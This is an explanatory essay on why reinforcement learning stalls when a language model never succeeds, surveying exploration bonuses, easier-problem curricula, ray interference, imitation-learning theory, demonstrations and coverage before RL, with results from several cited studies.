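
In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) looked for methods that work when a model never succeeds. Their task uses a star-shaped graph, with several branches leading out from a central point. The model reads a list of connections and must write the path from the centre to the tip of a particular branch. In the hard version there are ten branches of ten points each.

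Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never solved the hard version. Choosing a branch at random and copying it without mistakes would have worked about one time in ten, so the model evidently couldn't copy a branch reliably either.

Prakash and Buvanesh tried four methods. All four solved a version with three branches of three points, where the model began with a success rate of about 20%. On the hard version they all stayed at zero, for different reasons:

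- **Dr. GRPO**, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, had only zeros to compare.
- **VinePPO** tries to credit individual steps of reasoning. It writes several continuations from just before a step and several from just after, and credits the step with the change in average reward. When every continuation fails, the change is 0 − 0.
- **Progress rewards** use the same subtraction, but a different model, called the prover, writes the continuations. The original prover never succeeded. Two stronger provers, which solved the hard task about 65% and 85% of the time, gave non-zero credit to about 50% and 60% of steps. The learner's answers still degenerated into repeated words and characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers were too unlike the learner.
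- **Best-of-N fine-tuning** aims for at least one success among N attempts, which should encourage variety. Without successes, it can only make failures less probable. For N = 8, its formula gives each failure a weight of about 7, which Prakash and Buvanesh capped at 3. The answers degenerated here too. A stronger penalty for leaving the original model prevented this but produced no successes.

VinePPO and progress rewards use complete successes to calculate the dense reward they are meant to supply. The learner still failed when the stronger provers provided a signal, so a reward that varies from step to step is not enough by itself.

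### Rewarding variety

Qu and colleagues tested other ways to make attempts more varied. They used mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts.

One method was an entropy bonus, which rewards a model for spreading its probability more evenly over the possible next tokens. Entropy, the measure of that evenness, soon grew out of control, and the model solved about as few hard problems as it did with ordinary training.

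Looser clipping raises GRPO's limit on how much an update can gain by making a token more probable. This should let the model learn more from a rare success, but in Qu and colleagues' runs it raised entropy and solved no more problems. They explain that a rare success consists of text to which the model gives low probability, and one update can't make all of it probable. The update instead gives a large boost to words such as "Wait" and "maybe", after which the model spreads its probability over many possible continuations. This uncertainty builds up over many updates.

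Qu and colleagues also trained directly on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. This method gives failed attempts some of the credit for a success in the same group. With one success in eight attempts and k = 4, each failure gets 3/7 as much credit as the success. Sharing credit preserves variety on problems the model sometimes solves, but it weakens the signal from a rare success. If every attempt fails, none gets any credit. Larger values of k gave worse results, even when success was measured by pass@k.

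Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, had more success by comparing whole answers. As a model processes an answer, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. Averaging the hidden states gives one vector h for the answer. Its novelty relative to earlier answers is

hᵀΣ⁻¹h, where Σ = λI + the sum of h′h′ᵀ over the earlier answers h′

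I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that keeps Σ invertible. The novelty is high when h points in a direction that few earlier answers share. For example, if λ = 1 and three earlier answers have the same vector of length 1, a fourth answer with that vector has a novelty of 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. If the fourth answer instead has a vector of length 1 at right angles to theirs, its novelty is 1.

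Tuyls and colleagues first used this to choose which answers to check. The model writes a large pool of answers, and the method picks a varied subset for the scorer. For Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, this improved the average number of checks needed to find a correct answer by more than 50% on four mathematics and programming benchmarks. In a test on protein sequences, which used computed plausibility scores instead of laboratory work, the average fell from 240.3 checks to 6.7. The method reduces only the number of checks, because the model must still write the whole pool.

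They then added the novelty score to the reward during GRPO training. On AIME 2024 problems, the resulting model was as likely to succeed at least once in 80 attempts as a model trained with ordinary GRPO was in 256.

The method almost always improved strong models, but the weakest, with half a billion parameters, did not improve or got worse. It also did not help when a high sampling temperature made the answers more random, probably because incoherent answers look novel too.

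Unlike training on pass@k, training with the novelty bonus can update the model when every answer in a group fails, because the failed answers can receive different bonuses. But the update then favours the least typical failure, which is useful only if the model's unusual answers are still sensible. The reported gains in mathematics and programming come from benchmarks that the models could already partly solve, so they don't show that novelty can lead a model to its first success.

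### When easier problems help

Easier problems can give a learner successes to learn from. Prakash and Buvanesh mixed the hard graphs with an equal number of graphs that had five branches of five points each. Dr. GRPO then learned to solve the hard task with no change to the algorithm.

Two other sets of easy graphs didn't help. On graphs with two branches of five points, the model learned to explore two branches and then answer, which fails on graphs with ten branches. On graphs with five branches of two points, it learned to look up the destination in the list and showed no sign of backing out of a wrong branch. In both cases the training reward settled at about 0.5, because the model solved only the easy half of the mixture.

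An equal mixture of all four kinds of graph also worked. Prakash and Buvanesh therefore recommend including every available difficulty instead of trying to guess the right one. They think the useful graphs teach skills, such as following a branch to its end and coming back. The model can then search over combinations of skills, which are far fewer than combinations of tokens.

Qu and colleagues found nearly the opposite in mathematics. They trained on 256 hard problems, alone or together with easy ones that the model solved about 30% of the time:

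| Training problems | Hard set, 1 attempt | Hard set, 16 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.57% | 7.42% | 48.13% |
| 256 hard | 13.55% | 32.89% | 49.58% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.22% | 23.81% | 57.19% |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | 2.24% | 25.12% | 61.88% |

The easy problems improved results on the AIME benchmark but held back progress on the hard set. Dilution may explain some of this, since only about a fifth of the problems in the last row are hard. But dilution alone would only slow progress, and Qu and colleagues report that success on the hard set levelled off early. Starting some attempts from part of a worked solution removed most of the loss.

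They attribute the loss to ray interference, which Schaul, Borsa and colleagues describe in *Ray Interference* (2019). It occurs only when both improving at one task makes the learner worse at another and the learner improves more slowly on tasks at which it rarely succeeds.

The simplest example has two prompts and two possible answers. Each prompt has a different right answer, and one shared parameter makes the same answer more likely for both. Let J₁ and J₂ be the success probabilities on the two prompts. When the learner follows the exact gradient, J₂ changes at the rate

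2[J₂(1 − J₂)]² − J₁(1 − J₁) × J₂(1 − J₂)

The first term is what the learner gains on the hard prompt from its own successes there. The second term is what it loses on that prompt, through the shared parameter, as it learns the easy one. If J₁ is 0.5 and J₂ is 0.01, the gain is about 0.0002 and the loss about 0.0025, so the learner gets worse at the hard prompt while it learns the easy one. The loss fades once J₁ is close to 1, but by then J₂ is even lower. Since the gain shrinks roughly with the square of J₂, a long plateau follows.

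Schaul and colleagues found no such plateau when they trained the same learner directly on the correct answers. The learner no longer had to produce a correct answer before it could learn from one, so a low J₂ did not slow it down.

Interference can also be positive, when learning one task helps with another. Qu and colleagues tested this by training on one hard problem and one easy problem. An unrelated easy problem made the hard one take much longer to learn. A related problem, equally easy for the base model, did less harm. The paper is inconsistent about whether the related problem helped. Compared with training on the hard problem alone, learning was slightly faster according to the main text but slower according to a figure caption.

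Neither study tested why their results differ, so any explanation is an inference. The most likely reason is that the same procedure solves all the star graphs, easy or hard, while a typical easy mathematics problem has much less in common with a hard one. The weaker of the two strong provers had trained only on graphs with five branches of five points, and it still solved about 65% of the hard graphs. When the model learned a habit from the easy graphs that didn't extend to ten branches, Prakash and Buvanesh saw no progress on the hard task either.

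The two models also started at different levels. The model in the graph study never solved the hard task, so there was no progress for easier examples to disrupt. Qu and colleagues' base model succeeded in 0.57% of attempts on the hard set, which was enough for training on that set alone to work.

Gaps in difficulty between training problems may also slow learning. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified model mathematically and found that when difficulty rises smoothly, each level brings the next within reach, but a gap causes a long plateau. Problems with a 30% success rate may be too easy to bring problems that the model failed 128 times within reach. A smoother range of difficulty could explain why, in Liao and colleagues' training runs, Qwen3-4B eventually solved nearly all the problems it had failed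 at first.

*Cog-DRIFT* (2026) does not need to find related tasks because it rewrites the hard problems in easier forms. Up to 18.9% of the hard problems became solvable during training, compared with the 1–4% the paper cites for earlier methods. This fits the explanation based on relatedness, because an easier form of a problem is about as closely related to it as a training example can be.

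## What does a demonstration tell a learner, and what does it leave out?

Easier problems help only if the learner can solve some of them. A demonstration doesn't require the learner to solve anything, because it is already a success, even if the learner would never have produced it.

### How much one example is worth

Suppose a task has ten steps, each with five options, only one of which is right. A learner that guesses at random succeeds with probability p = 0.2¹⁰, or about once in 9.8 million attempts.

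An event of probability q carries log₂(1/q) bits of information. Singling out a success from everything the learner might do therefore takes log₂(1/p) bits. For this task, that is 10 × log₂ 5, or about 23 bits.

When the learner makes its own attempt, it finds out only whether it passed. A pass carries log₂(1/p) bits but happens with probability p, so the expected information is

p × log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1/(1 − p))

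This comes to about 2.5 millionths of a bit, most of it from the tiny chance of a pass. A failure carries only about 0.15 millionths of a bit, because the learner was almost certain to fail.

| Success probability p | Bits to single out a success | Expected bits from one pass-or-fail result | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.47 | 7 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.081 | 82 |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 0.011 | 870 |
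| 0.2¹⁰ | 23.2 | 0.0000025 | 9.2 million |

By this measure, a demonstration is worth about nine million attempts at the hardest task but only one at a task the learner solves half the time.

The calculation assumes that the learner knows the demonstration is a success and absorbs everything in it, but a learner rarely absorbs that much from a single training update. The calculation also covers only one prompt, and knowing the right ten steps for one problem may not help with the next.

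A real demonstration contains much more than the information that separates success from failure. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, a model late in pretraining can learn about 3 bits from each token of text. At that rate, a 100-token email declining a meeting carries about 300 bits. If the model already declines meetings successfully half the time, only one of those bits is about how to succeed. The rest describe which of the many good emails this person wrote. A learner that copies the email learns the greeting and the excuse along with the refusal.

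Learning from attempts also takes more computation than learning from examples. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that supervised training gets a signal from every token, while reinforcement learning may get one number after hundreds of thousands of tokens. The model must also generate those tokens itself, which is much slower than processing existing text.

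### Recorded experts and experts who answer questions

A recorded demonstration contains only what the expert did in the situations the expert reached. If the learner starts its email differently than the expert did, the recording doesn't show how to continue, but an expert available during training can.

An algorithm called DAgger learns from what the expert would do next. AggreVaTe, which *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2014) introduced, instead learns from the expert's cost-to-go, which is the total cost that would follow each possible action if the expert took over afterwards.

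The paper explains the difference with a car near a cliff. An expert who has just gone over the edge can only keep the wheel straight, which is easy to imitate. A learner that counts only how often it agrees with the expert might therefore learn to drive off the cliff. Even a rough estimate of how bad that outcome is would prevent this.

Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues (2017), in *Deeply AggreVaTeD*, calculated how much the cost-to-go can help. Their example is a tree of S states in which the learner goes left or right at each fork and pays a random cost at the end. They measure regret, the total extra cost over N attempts compared with an optimal policy:

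- Without an expert, the expected regret of any reinforcement learning algorithm is at least of order √(S × N).
- With the optimal expert's exact cost-to-go, the regret of AggreVaTe is at most of order ln S, however large N is.

A tree with 20 forks on each path has about a million endings and two million states. After 100 million attempts, ignoring constant factors, the first expression comes to about 14 million and the second to about 15. The expert helps so much because each answer eliminates half of the remaining tree. If the learner goes right at the first fork and the expert shows that left was better, it never needs to explore the right half.

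The theorem assumes that the expert is optimal and that the learner can get the true cost of both actions at every fork it visits. If those costs are noisy but correct on average, regret grows with √N, but still only with powers of ln S. For general problems with finitely many states, Sun and colleagues compare their guarantee with one for a leading reinforcement learning method and find a polynomial advantage instead of an exponential one, a factor of about √(H × A × S) for H steps and A actions.

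For a writing task, such an expert would have to know how well any unfinished text could still turn out, and developers rarely have a way to score unfinished texts that accurately. The proofs also don't cover neural networks. In Prakash and Buvanesh's graph task, giving the learner credit based on a strong model's chances of success made its answers degenerate.

Sun and colleagues did train neural networks successfully on another task, which was to work out the grammatical structure of handwritten algebra. The expert knew the correct structure, and the score was the share of symbols attached to the right parent:

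| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None (random policy) | about 15% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 25.6% |
| Copying recorded expert actions | 81.3% |
| Copying, then reinforcement learning | 82.6% |
| Asking for the expert's cost-to-go | 92.4% |

Both kinds of expert help did far better than reinforcement learning alone. The 11-point advantage of asking over copying is less certain, because the reported spread in the scores is about 10 points.

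### Do copying mistakes add up?

The usual argument for an expert who answers questions is that small copying errors grow. Suppose a learner copies the expert wrongly in a fraction ε of steps, measured in situations from the recordings. One mistake may take it somewhere unfamiliar, where in the worst case every later step is wrong too. If the first mistake comes at step t of T, the learner gets T − t + 1 steps wrong. Adding this up over every possible first mistake gives at most

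ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1)/2

If a learner has a probability ε = 0.001 of making a mistake at each step in situations like those demonstrated, it could take about five wrong steps on average in a 100-step task, compared with 0.1 if one mistake didn't lead to others. In a 200-step task, it could take about 20. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the learner's shortfall relative to the expert can grow with the square of the task's length. DAgger reduces this growth to linear if the expert could recover from any single mistake with little loss, because the learner asks the expert what to do in the situations that its own mistakes lead to.

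The quadratic bound applies when every step has its own reward. If one reward between 0 and 1 covers the whole text, the learner can lose at most 1, and the chance of making any mistake is at most ε × T. The expected loss is therefore also at most ε × T, which grows only linearly with length.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that even linear growth is avoidable. Behaviour cloning is the research term for training a policy to predict an expert's recorded actions. With the logarithmic loss, it is the same calculation as supervised fine-tuning. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, Foster and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

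expert's expected reward − learner's expected reward ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here R is the largest possible total reward, n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The length of the task doesn't appear.

The proof compares complete attempts, whereas the older analysis multiplied the average error per step by the number of steps. The expert and the learner are in the same situation until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree at some point is the same whether one follows the expert's attempts or the learner's. The learner's errors can therefore be measured fairly on recordings of the expert. The logarithmic loss adds up log-probabilities over the whole text, so it fits the probability of the complete text directly.

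The result requires that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly and that it uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. Without shared parameters, |Π| can grow with length. If the expert's choices vary, as when a person writes the same email differently each time, the error shrinks as 1/√n instead of 1/n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. With a single outcome reward, the error still doesn't depend on length.

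Foster and colleagues trained copies of experts on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and the copies did no worse on longer tasks. In simplified experiments with text, performance also depended little on length, though the results were less clear-cut.

They also proved that, under the same conditions, asking for the expert's actions during training can't in general give a better guarantee than using recordings. This is consistent with Sun and colleagues' result, because their expert reveals costs as well as actions, and they compare it with having no expert at all.

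The condition most likely to fail is that the learner can represent the expert. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied this failure in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They measured error by the squared Hellinger distance, which is the sum of (√P − √Q)² over all texts, where P and Q are the probabilities that the expert and the learner give to a text. Even if some available model has an error of only ε², next-token prediction may yield one whose error is of order ε² × H, where H is the length of the text, so copying errors can again grow with length.

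A modified loss can guarantee an error of at most roughly H times the best possible error, but no loss that adds up errors token by token can do substantially better. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the demonstrations contain enough information to avoid this factor of H, but extracting it can take an impractical amount of computation. For one simple family of models, they prove under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can guarantee an error within a constant multiple of the best possible.

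Imitation errors can be worse outside text. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that they can grow exponentially with sequence length when actions are continuous, even if the expert and the learner are both simple. This result doesn't carry over to writing, because a learner can match the expert's token exactly, whereas its steering angle would always be slightly off.

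### When the learner can't do what the expert does

An expert may also succeed in a way that the learner can't. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano gives the example of a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, taking about three seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5%. The robot would need ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock the pile over just as the person does.

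Christiano argues that, by many natural definitions of imitation, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time. If the robot fails with probability f and otherwise stacks slowly, it matches the person only when both fail. This happens with probability 0.05 × f, which is highest when f = 1. An evaluator trying to tell them apart would immediately recognise slow stacking as the robot's.

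The KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, gives the same answer. Measured over the robot's behaviour, it is infinite if the robot ever stacks slowly, because the person never does. If the robot always fails, it is log₂(1/0.05), or 4.3 bits. Supervised fine-tuning, which measures the divergence over the person's behaviour instead, doesn't help either. It raises the probability of failing and of fast stacking, which the robot can't carry out, but not of slow stacking, because no demonstration shows it.

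A better statistical method wouldn't solve this. The ideal method that Rohatgi and colleagues describe would get close to the best available copy, which by Hellinger distance is also the robot that always fails.

The same thing could happen in writing if a skilled mathematician skips steps in a proof. A small model that needs to write out every step may learn to skip them too, and get the answer wrong.

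A contributor to the forum discussion *Just Imitate Humans?* accepts that an imitator might fail like this if it has too few examples or predicts badly, but argues that it will still learn every human skill it is capable of learning. The contributor adds that wanting the system simply to solve the task amounts to wishing for a safe general AI. This is a reasonable defence of imitation by a very capable learner, but it doesn't help the robot, because the person doesn't stack slowly.

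Christiano's main answer is to go back to maximising something, such as the outcome or a rater's score for how well the robot's actions reproduce the intended behaviour. Christiano would also like to avoid some of the risks of maximisation, and so in *Mimicry and meeting halfway* proposes having the expert adapt to the learner. The proposal is a game with three players:

- **Hugh**, a person, must always complete the task, but tries to look like the AI while doing it.
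- **Arthur**, the AI being trained, tries to look like Hugh.
- **Eva**, another AI, looks at what each of them did and guesses who did it.

In the block example, Eva would soon learn that fast stacking identifies Hugh, so Hugh would slow down to fool her. The behaviour that Arthur imitates would then include slow, successful stacking, which Arthur can do. The requirement that Hugh always succeeds removes the need to write a reward for a standing tower.

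This works only for tasks that both players can do in the same way. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, each can move, but not in a way the other can match. Christiano acknowledges that the result may be much weaker than either player. The game also takes a lot of human work, and Hugh has to understand what distinguishes his behavior from Arthur's. The contributor to *Just Imitate Humans?* suspects that it combines the worst of both approaches, or at least does no better than imitation.

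It clearly does better on the blocks, because it turns certain failure into success. A developer could also use the idea informally, for example by asking mathematicians to write proofs with every step included. It is less promising when the expert can't work out how the learner could succeed, and working that out may be harder than doing the task.

### When the expert knows more

Experts may also rely on information the learner doesn't have. For example, someone who declines a meeting because of a dentist's appointment has looked at a calendar, but the learner sees only the request and the reply.

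In *Against mimicry*, Christiano answers that the learner can use the information it has to predict what the person would do. This makes the task well defined but doesn't guarantee a good result. Suppose people decline for three equally common reasons: the dentist, travel and another meeting. A perfect predictor will give each reason a third of the time and be wrong in two thirds of its emails. It would do better to leave out the reason or ask for one. But the experts never needed to ask, so, as with the blocks, the learner needs to do something that no demonstration shows.

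Sometimes the learner can recover what is missing from earlier observations. In one of Sun and colleagues' simulated control tasks, the expert saw the full state of the system, while the learner saw only the positions of its parts. A few successive positions are enough to work out how fast something is moving, and a learner using a network with memory reached 92% of the expert's performance. Reinforcement learning without the expert made no progress. The learner could also ask for the expert's cost-to-go during training, so the result may not hold for recorded demonstrations. Memory also doesn't help when earlier observations contain no trace of the missing information, as when a meeting request doesn't mention a dentist's appointment.

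### Learning from bad advice

The expert has been good at the task so far, but Kadkol and Wong (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, tested one that is not. In a small grid, their learner has to fetch a key, unlock a door, put down the key and pick up a box in the next room. It earns a reward only if it finishes the whole task.

The expert was a set of rules written by a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which divided the task into eight skills. Kadkol and Wong started from rules that solved the task perfectly, then replaced one or two of the skills with random actions, so that the expert might, for example, wander instead of walking to the box.

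Instead of copying the rules' actions, the learner started with estimates of how promising each situation was:

1. Kadkol and Wong ran the rules for 200 episodes and kept the failures as well as the successes.
2. They trained a network to copy the rules. The rules used the full state of the grid, but the network saw only the learner's limited view.
3. They ran this copy for another 200 episodes and recorded how much discounted reward followed each moment.
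4. They trained a second network to predict that reward from the learner's view.
5. They gave a Q-learner the prediction as its initial estimate for every action in that situation.

The learner therefore began with a higher estimate for being near the box with the door open, but with no preference for turning left or right. Wiewiora showed that setting initial estimates is equivalent to potential-based shaping, which helps explain why this is safe. The damaged rules provide a rough estimate of the chance of success from each situation, which a learner that has never succeeded can't work out for itself.

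Results depended on which skill was damaged. Rewards here are averages per episode, with a maximum of about 1:

| Damaged skill | Rules followed directly | Learner after training |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the door or picking up the key | about 0.88 | about 0.9 within 500,000 steps |
| Walking to the door | about 0.56 | similar, after a short delay |
| Walking to the box | about 0.2 | similar, but only near the end of training |

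Without advice, the learner stayed near zero. With two damaged skills, most versions still learned the task within 1 to 1.5 million steps. The slowest, which had to find both the door and the box by itself, levelled off at about 0.6.

Kadkol and Wong also trained the learner directly on the actions in successful episodes. It did well at first, because it was repeating the advice, but its performance fell to nearly zero between 500,000 and a million steps. With one damaged skill, its performance had recovered only to between 0.4 and 0.7 by two million steps.

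To explore, the learner that used estimates followed the rules on about a quarter of its steps early in training, and occasionally until the end. Comparing it with the unaided learner therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the estimates. The comparison with the learner that copied actions is more informative because both explored in the same way, although the two methods also differed in which episodes they used.

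Even when the most harmful single skill was damaged, the rules still earned some reward. If the advice never succeeds, every estimate is zero and gives the learner no useful information to start from. A grid with a handful of actions is also much simpler than text, where a model would have to judge unfinished proofs it has never seen.

### What does reward add to good demonstrations?

A learner that only imitates doesn't aim to do better than the expert, because reward plays no part in its training. The average log loss on demonstrations equals

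entropy of the expert's choices + KL divergence from the expert to the learner

The learner can't change the first term, and the second reaches its minimum of zero when the learner does exactly what the expert does. If an expert writes a clear refusal 90% of the time and rambles 10% of the time, a perfect imitator also rambles 10% of the time, and rambling less would increase its loss.

An imitator may still beat the expert by accident. For example, if a developer always uses the model's most probable answer, the model may not repeat the expert's occasional mistakes. Christiano also suggests raising the limit on an imitator's performance by recording a person working with an AI's help and training another AI to imitate the pair.

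Learners that use the expert's cost-to-go can outperform the expert. They choose the action that would turn out best if the expert took over afterward, which is at least as good as the expert's own choice. Sun and colleagues' learner beat its expert by 25% at balancing a pole on a cart and by 5.8% at swinging up a jointed arm. The costs give the learner information about reward, so this isn't pure imitation.

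Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, asked Christiano what reinforcement learning would add if a demonstrator already performed as well as the developer wanted. Dai listed the usual reasons for using it: nobody can demonstrate the task, judging takes less work than demonstrating, or the developer wants a system that outperforms the demonstrator. None of these seemed to apply to Christiano's plans.

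Reinforcement learning adds little if the learner can represent the expert's policy, has the same information as the expert and gets enough demonstrations. Foster and colleagues prove that the learner's reward then approaches the expert's. When any of these conditions fails, imitating a demonstrator who performs at the desired level doesn't bring the learner to that level. Reward is useful then because it can be used to compare things the learner can actually do. A reward of 1 for a standing tower and 0 for a fallen one should lead a robot to stack slowly rather than fail, although no demonstration shows slow stacking. Similarly, a scorer that checks facts would give a higher score to an email that asks for a reason than to one that invents a reason.

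But reward can reinforce slow stacking only if the robot tries it. A robot that imitated the person too closely would knock over the pile every time and never earn a reward.

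## How does imitation before reinforcement learning change the odds?

More often, imitation is the reason a language model earns any reward at all. Pretraining is imitation on a very large scale, because the model learns to predict what people wrote next. A few of the pages it trains on contain proofs, programs or polite refusals that would earn reward if the model wrote them. Developers use demonstrations far more for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning than for anything else.

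### An early warm start

In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) wanted to train models directly on the scores researchers use to judge generated text. These scores measure how many words and short phrases a text shares with a human-written reference. The models wrote headlines, translated German into English and captioned images.

A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ ten-word texts. Ranzato and colleagues could never get REINFORCE to converge from a random start in a reasonable time, even though their scores gave partial credit.

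They therefore trained the model to predict the reference texts first. They describe the benefit in terms of perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing among at each step. A random model's perplexity is close to 10,000, while that of a good model trained on one of their datasets was 50. Over ten words, that reduces the effective number of choices from 10⁴⁰ to about 10¹⁷, and the remaining texts are much more likely to resemble the reference.

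The MIXER method then moves gradually from imitation to reward. At first the model imitates all but the last two or three words of each text. It writes those words itself, and REINFORCE trains it on them. The part it writes grows by two or three words at a time until it covers the whole text. Compared with imitation alone, MIXER raised the headline score from 13.0 to 16.2, the translation score from 17.7 to 20.7 and the caption score from 27.8 to 29.2. Combining imitation and reward without the gradual schedule wasn't enough to get training started from random weights.

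### What coverage measures

Imitation helps the later search by improving coverage, which Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define formally. Let π be a policy that does the task well and π̂ the model. Draw a prompt x at random and let π write a response y. The coverage profile is

Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = the probability that π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N

Cov_N is the share of good responses that the model is at least N times less likely to write than π is, so a lower value means better coverage. If every prompt has one right answer and π always gives it, π is 1/p times as likely as the model to write that answer, where p is the model's success probability on the prompt. Cov_N is then the share of prompts where p is at most 1/N.

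In best-of-N sampling, a scorer picks the best of N attempts. Chen and colleagues prove that this method does nearly as well as π if and only if coverage is good. The theory of reinforcement learning is less settled, but some form of coverage seems necessary there too, which agrees with Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's worst-case result.

Developers usually track a different number during imitation, the cross-entropy, which is the average log loss on example texts. Two models can have the same cross-entropy and very different coverage. Suppose again that each prompt has one right answer. Model A gives it a probability of 1% on every prompt. Model B gives it a probability of 100% on half the prompts and 0.01% on the other half:

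| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (average of ln 1/p) | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Cov₅₀₀ | 0 | 0.5 |
| Prompts solved in 1 attempt | 1% | 50% |
| Prompts solved within 500 attempts | 99.3% | 52.4% |
| Groups of eight with both successes and failures | 7.7% | 0.04% |

Model B looks much better before reinforcement learning, but it would learn almost nothing from that training because half its groups contain only successes and nearly all the others contain only failures.

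Cross-entropy limits how bad coverage can be. If KL is the divergence from π to the model over whole texts, then Cov_N ≤ KL / ln(N/e). But KL adds up over tokens, so a model with a divergence of 0.01 per token has a total of 10 over 1,000 tokens. The bound then guarantees Cov_N ≤ 0.1 only when N is at least about 10⁴⁴.

In practice, coverage can be much better than this bound suggests. Suppose one response in a million is of a kind missing from the training data, and the model gives that kind zero probability. The KL divergence is then infinite, but the model still covers all but a millionth of the responses.

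Chen and colleagues generalise from such cases with the coverage principle. They prove that next-token prediction improves coverage faster than it improves cross-entropy, and that long texts don't make coverage worse. They assume that the model can represent the process that produced the data, and that training finds the best fit to that data. When a simplified model is trained by ordinary gradient descent in a single pass, long texts do make coverage worse unless the developer normalises the gradients.

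In experiments on a graph task, the KL divergence kept falling throughout training while coverage sometimes got worse. Stopping at the lowest loss can therefore give reinforcement learning a worse starting point than an earlier checkpoint would.

### What poor coverage costs

A better search method can't fully make up for poor coverage. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) show this in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* by counting separately how many texts a learner samples and how many of those receive a score. They study a simplified model in which only the last layer learns. The objective is the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. If π* is the best policy for this objective, the coverage coefficient C is the largest value of π*(y | x) / π_base(y | x) over all prompts x and responses y.

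A method that deliberately seeks informative responses can learn from a modest number of scores, however large C is. The number grows with the square of the number of features in the last layer. But any method that gets its texts by sampling from the model must draw at least on the order of

min(C, e^(R/β))

samples, where R is the largest possible reward. The second term appears because the penalty limits how far π* can move from the base model. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, it is about 22,000.

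Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs few scores and a number of samples polynomial in C. It uses the base model to narrow down which responses are worth exploring. They prove that methods that only change the training objective, such as by adding an exploration bonus, can't in general offer the same guarantee in polynomial time.

Demonstrations help by changing the base model itself. After a developer fine-tunes on them, C may be much smaller before any search begins.

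### How many examples are enough?

Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Regime Changes Expose Formula Misuse in Large Language Models*, tested the effect of imitation by randomising how many examples a model was given before reinforcement learning. Their problems, mostly from atmospheric science, each describe a situation in which a familiar formula stops working. For example, the heating effect of a small rise in carbon dioxide is roughly proportional to the rise. But for a doubling, the proportional formula gives 5.35 watts per square metre, while the correct logarithmic formula gives 3.71. The model writes a program to calculate the answer and receives a reward of 1 if the result is correct and 0 otherwise.

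Ran and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning alone. They counted a type of problem as learned if the model's accuracy on new versions of it reached 50%. The base model's success rate was a good predictor:

| Base model's success rate per attempt | Types of problem learned |
|---|---|
| Under 0.5% | 6 of 32 |
| 0.5–2% | 10 of 14 |
| 2–10% | 7 of 9 |
| Over 10% | 10 of 10 |

More training didn't help with the hardest types. Ran and colleagues trained for another 200 steps on eight types the model had not learned, sampling each about ten times as often as before, but the model still learned none of them. For seven of the eight, not one of roughly 8,500 attempts earned a reward.

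The table alone doesn't show that a low success rate prevents learning, because the types of problem that the model rarely solves may also be harder to learn for other reasons. The randomised experiment separates the two:

1. Ran and colleagues chose 17 types of problem that the base model rarely solved even with 64 attempts and that reinforcement learning alone had failed to teach in two separate runs.
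2. They showed the base model the correct formula, had it write programs, and kept the ones that worked. They then removed the formula from the prompt, so that only the program contained it.
3. For each type of problem, in each of two new runs, they randomly chose whether the model would see 0, 1, 2 or 4 of these examples. This gave 34 cases.
4. They fine-tuned the model for one pass over the examples, mixed with its own solutions to other problems, and then used the same reinforcement learning in every case.

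Examples raised final accuracy by an average of 61 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 39 to 83. The model learned 16 of the 26 cases with examples and none of the 8 without. Six types of problem had examples in only one of the two runs. For four of these, accuracy was about 100% with examples and 0% without, and the reverse never happened.

With one example, accuracy was only 3.3% after fine-tuning, but reinforcement learning raised it to 55.0%. With four examples, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 50.6% to 87.5%. One example was too few to teach the model to solve the problem reliably, but it often raised the success rate enough for reinforcement learning to improve it further.

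The success rate after fine-tuning also helped predict which cases the model would learn. Across this experiment and a smaller one with Ministral 3 8B, the fine-tuned model succeeded in at least 2% of attempts in 22 of the cases with examples, and it later learned all 22. Ran and colleagues chose the 2% threshold after seeing the data, so it still needs to be tested on new data. The threshold is plausible because, at a 2% success rate, about 15% of groups of eight attempts contain a success, and their training replaced groups without a signal by sampling more. Below 0.5%, the success rate did not predict which cases the model learned.

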